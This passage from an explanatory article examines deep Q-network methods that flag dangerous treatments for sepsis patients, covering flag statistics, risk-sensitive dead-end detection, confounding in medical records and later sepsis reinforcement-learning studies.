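| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

The main result, in the second row, is that a day before the end, the networks flagged more than 12 percent of the treatments given to patients who died and 0.6 percent of those given to survivors. If all the test patients had stayed that long, that would be about 34 correct flags and 16 false ones. The 48-hour result rests on far fewer patients, since 2.7 percent of the 282 test patients who died is at most seven people. The flags also miss most deaths. Four hours before the end, 78 percent of the dying patients were in a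 state without a red flag.

Lasting flags were more informative than single ones. About a third of the patients who died stayed under a red flag for eight hours or more, compared with 0.5 percent of survivors.

The table can't establish Fatemi and colleagues' conclusion that the flagged treatments reduced the patients' chances of survival. A treatment also gets a flag when the patient is so ill that every treatment has a low value, and a day before the end the networks flagged nearly as many states (10.6 percent) as treatments (12.2 percent). Showing that a particular dose did harm would require its value to be clearly worse than that of other doses in the same state.

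The researchers made such a comparison for 151 patients with enough data before and after their first flag, 74 of whom died. Four to eight hours before the flag, the estimated values fell and the doses of both drugs rose sharply. The treatments given were rated clearly worse than the fifth best of the 25 treatments. However, lining patients up at the moment a value crosses a threshold guarantees a fall just before it. The fifth best of many noisy estimates also looks good partly by luck. If all 25 treatments had a true danger of 0.10 and the errors were spread evenly between -0.05 and 0.05, the fifth lowest estimate would average 0.069, so the dose a patient received would seem worse than an alternative that was no safer.

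### Looking at the worst outcomes

In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) try to raise the flags earlier. Their networks learn the distribution of possible totals for each treatment instead of the average. The program draws 1,000 values from this distribution and averages the worst fraction α of them (the worst 100 when α = 0.1). The result is the *conditional value at risk*. It is never better than the ordinary average, so a patient's danger score goes up and tends to cross a given threshold sooner.

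They also added the CQL penalty, which lowers the estimated value of untried treatments. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reversed the penalty's sign for their safety critic, but here danger is a negative reward, so lowering a treatment's value already raises its estimated danger.

The data covered 6,188 sepsis patients, 836 of whom died, in one-hour steps. They came from MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same Boston hospital. The new method raised its first flag about 10 hours earlier on average than the 2021 method. The reported 20 percent gain in detection is a rise in the area under the ROC curve from 0.66 to 0.79, not a 20 percent increase in the deaths caught.

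The earlier warnings have a drawback. The table shows how many test patients got at least one flag during their stay. The last column is calculated from the other two and the number of deaths in the test set.

| Method | Patients who died, flagged | Survivors flagged | Share of flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method, yellow thresholds | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| New method, α = 1 (plain average) | 58% | 16% | 36% |
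| New method, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| New method, α = 0.05 | 95% | 80% | 16% |

In the last row the flag is almost useless to a doctor, because 13.5 percent of all patients, flagged and unflagged together, died. The low false-alarm rates from 2021, one or two percent, were measured at a single moment. Such a rate can grow to 11 percent over a whole stay, as in the first row, though the two studies used different patients.

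A stay's total is −1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient survives. If the true risk of death is 5 percent, half of the worst 10 percent of outcomes are deaths, so their average is −0.5, the threshold Killian and colleagues used. An exact network would therefore raise a flag at a risk of 5 percent with α = 0.1 and at 50 percent with α = 1. For exact networks, lowering α would be the same as lowering the threshold on an ordinary probability, which makes flags earlier and false alarms more common. In practice the match is approximate, because the learned ranges are not exactly two-valued.

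A lower threshold can't improve the ranking of patients, so the better ranking score must come from better training. Adding only the CQL penalty to the older networks raised the score from 0.66 to 0.77, about four fifths of the total gain. Learning the range without the penalty also gave 0.77, and combining them gave 0.79. The penalty has to stay small, because the new method did worse than the old one with weights above 0.2. The tuned weight was 0.035.

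In LifeGate, where the dead ends are known, the new method warned three steps earlier on average over 10,000 runs of two bad policies. The warnings came before the agent entered the dead-end zone, when changing course could still help. Nobody can make this check on hospital data, because no record shows when a patient's death became inevitable.

### What medical records cannot show

Doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, and they see things that the 44 measurements leave out, such as a patient's colour or confusion. Suppose a group of patients looks identical in the records, but half are severely ill. The severe cases all get a vasopressor, which lowers their death rate from 50 percent to 40 percent. The mild cases get none, and 5 percent of them die. The recorded death rate is then 40 percent with the drug and 5 percent without it, so a network that fits the records perfectly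 will flag a drug that saves lives. This is called *confounding*, and more records of the same kind won't remove it, because they leave out the same information.

Fatemi and colleagues answer that the survivors and non-survivors in their first-flag group had similar values and similar SOFA scores, a standard measure of organ failure, before the flag. This makes a large difference in recorded severity unlikely, but the patients may still have differed in severity that wasn't recorded. They leave the causal question to later work, and Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about any treatment.

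The word "whatever" in the definition of a dead end also covers only the 25 treatments the networks choose among, which are doses of fluids and vasopressors. Antibiotics, surgery and dialysis are not included, so a patient whom an operation could save may still count as being in a dead end. At best, the estimate shows that no dose of fluids and vasopressors, as one hospital gave them, would have prevented the death.

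Some of the deaths also followed a decision to stop trying to cure the patient. The 2021 paper reprints notes on three patients who died, and staff had switched two of them to comfort care shortly before death. The network counts these like any other death. If staff stopped treatment because of a red flag, the patient would die and the record would seem to confirm the flag. The researchers say that the flags should only draw a doctor's attention to a patient, and that nobody should use them to withhold treatment.

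Other errors can make a treatment look too safe. They come from extrapolating to rarely given doses and from taking the maximum in the training target. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge these problems and note that overestimated values lead to fewer false alarms and more misses. Using the median makes readings from the finished network less sensitive to these errors, but the training target still uses the treatment that looks best. The proof of security tolerates some error, provided that the values in dead ends have converged to −1 and the other values don't exceed their own Bellman targets, but overestimation breaks the second condition.

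Neither study tested what happens when doctors act on the flags, so the results show that flags are associated with death but not that using them prevents it. Both studies used patients from a single hospital. The 2021 study didn't check whether the flags work equally well for patients of different ages, sexes or backgrounds.

### Sepsis research since 2024

Most later work with deep Q-networks and sepsis records recommends doses instead of flagging dangerous ones, but it is relevant to the same weaknesses. One weakness is averaging readings over four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure drops in the first hour and recovers in the third because of a drug, the average hides the crisis and puts a large dose beside a nearly normal reading. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, pair each average with the treatment given in the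 following window, which keeps that treatment's effect out of the state. They trained policies on MIMIC-III with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall, though this varied with the training method. They compared dosing policies, so the effect of shorter steps on danger flags remains to be measured.

Their networks use batch-constrained Q-learning, which excludes from the training target any dose that doctors would rarely give in that state. This directly addresses the problem of untried doses, which made the median necessary. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers, 2025) applies the same algorithm to 18,573 MIMIC-III patients. About 6 percent of them died, against 9.6 percent in the 2021 study, although both studies selected patients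 from the same database by similar procedures. A network trained on one group would give badly calibrated death rates for the other.

Researchers can't try a new policy on patients, as *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out, so they estimate its value from old records. The usual method, *weighted importance sampling*, gives more weight to stays in which the doctors did what the new policy would have done. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) applies it to 6,928 patients. The weights multiply at each step, so if the policy always gives a treatment that doctors gave half the time, a matching stay of 18 steps gets a weight of 2¹⁸, or about 262,000. A handful of patients can therefore determine the estimate.

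The gains measured on old records tend to be small. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an estimated reward of −5.33 for its learned policy on MIMIC-III, compared with −5.59 for the doctors and −8.27 for random doses. The policy's small advantage over the doctors could easily come from confounding.

At least one recent study tested its results beyond the records it learned from. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, trained a double deep Q-network with the CQL penalty on 25,370 stays from MIMIC-IV. Their policies were associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support, with about the same mortality as policies trained on survival alone, and the findings held up in external validation. That validation covered recommended doses, not danger flags,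 and also relied on past records.

Tan and colleagues also offer a possible check on the idea of a dead end. A language model read each patient's discharge summary and scored the course of the illness from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means death after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed, and 2 means death after a long and largely irreversible decline. If dead-end flags work as intended, they should appear earlier and last longer in patients who scored 2. However, the summaries are judgments by people who already knew the outcome.

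A simulator allows a stricter check. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, built one from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients, with 716 states and the same 25 combinations of doses. In many states, most doses were too rare for an estimate, so they kept only those that occurred more than 20 times. Choosing randomly among the remaining doses saves 78 percent of the simulated patients and the best policy saves 88 percent, so even the best policy leaves more than half as many deaths as random treatment. The whole model is a table, so a programmer can compute the exact minimum probability of death for every state and dose, then train a deep Q-network on simulated stays and count the dangerous states it misses. That count would apply only to the simulated patients, and Choudhary and colleagues warn against using their model to guide medical practice.
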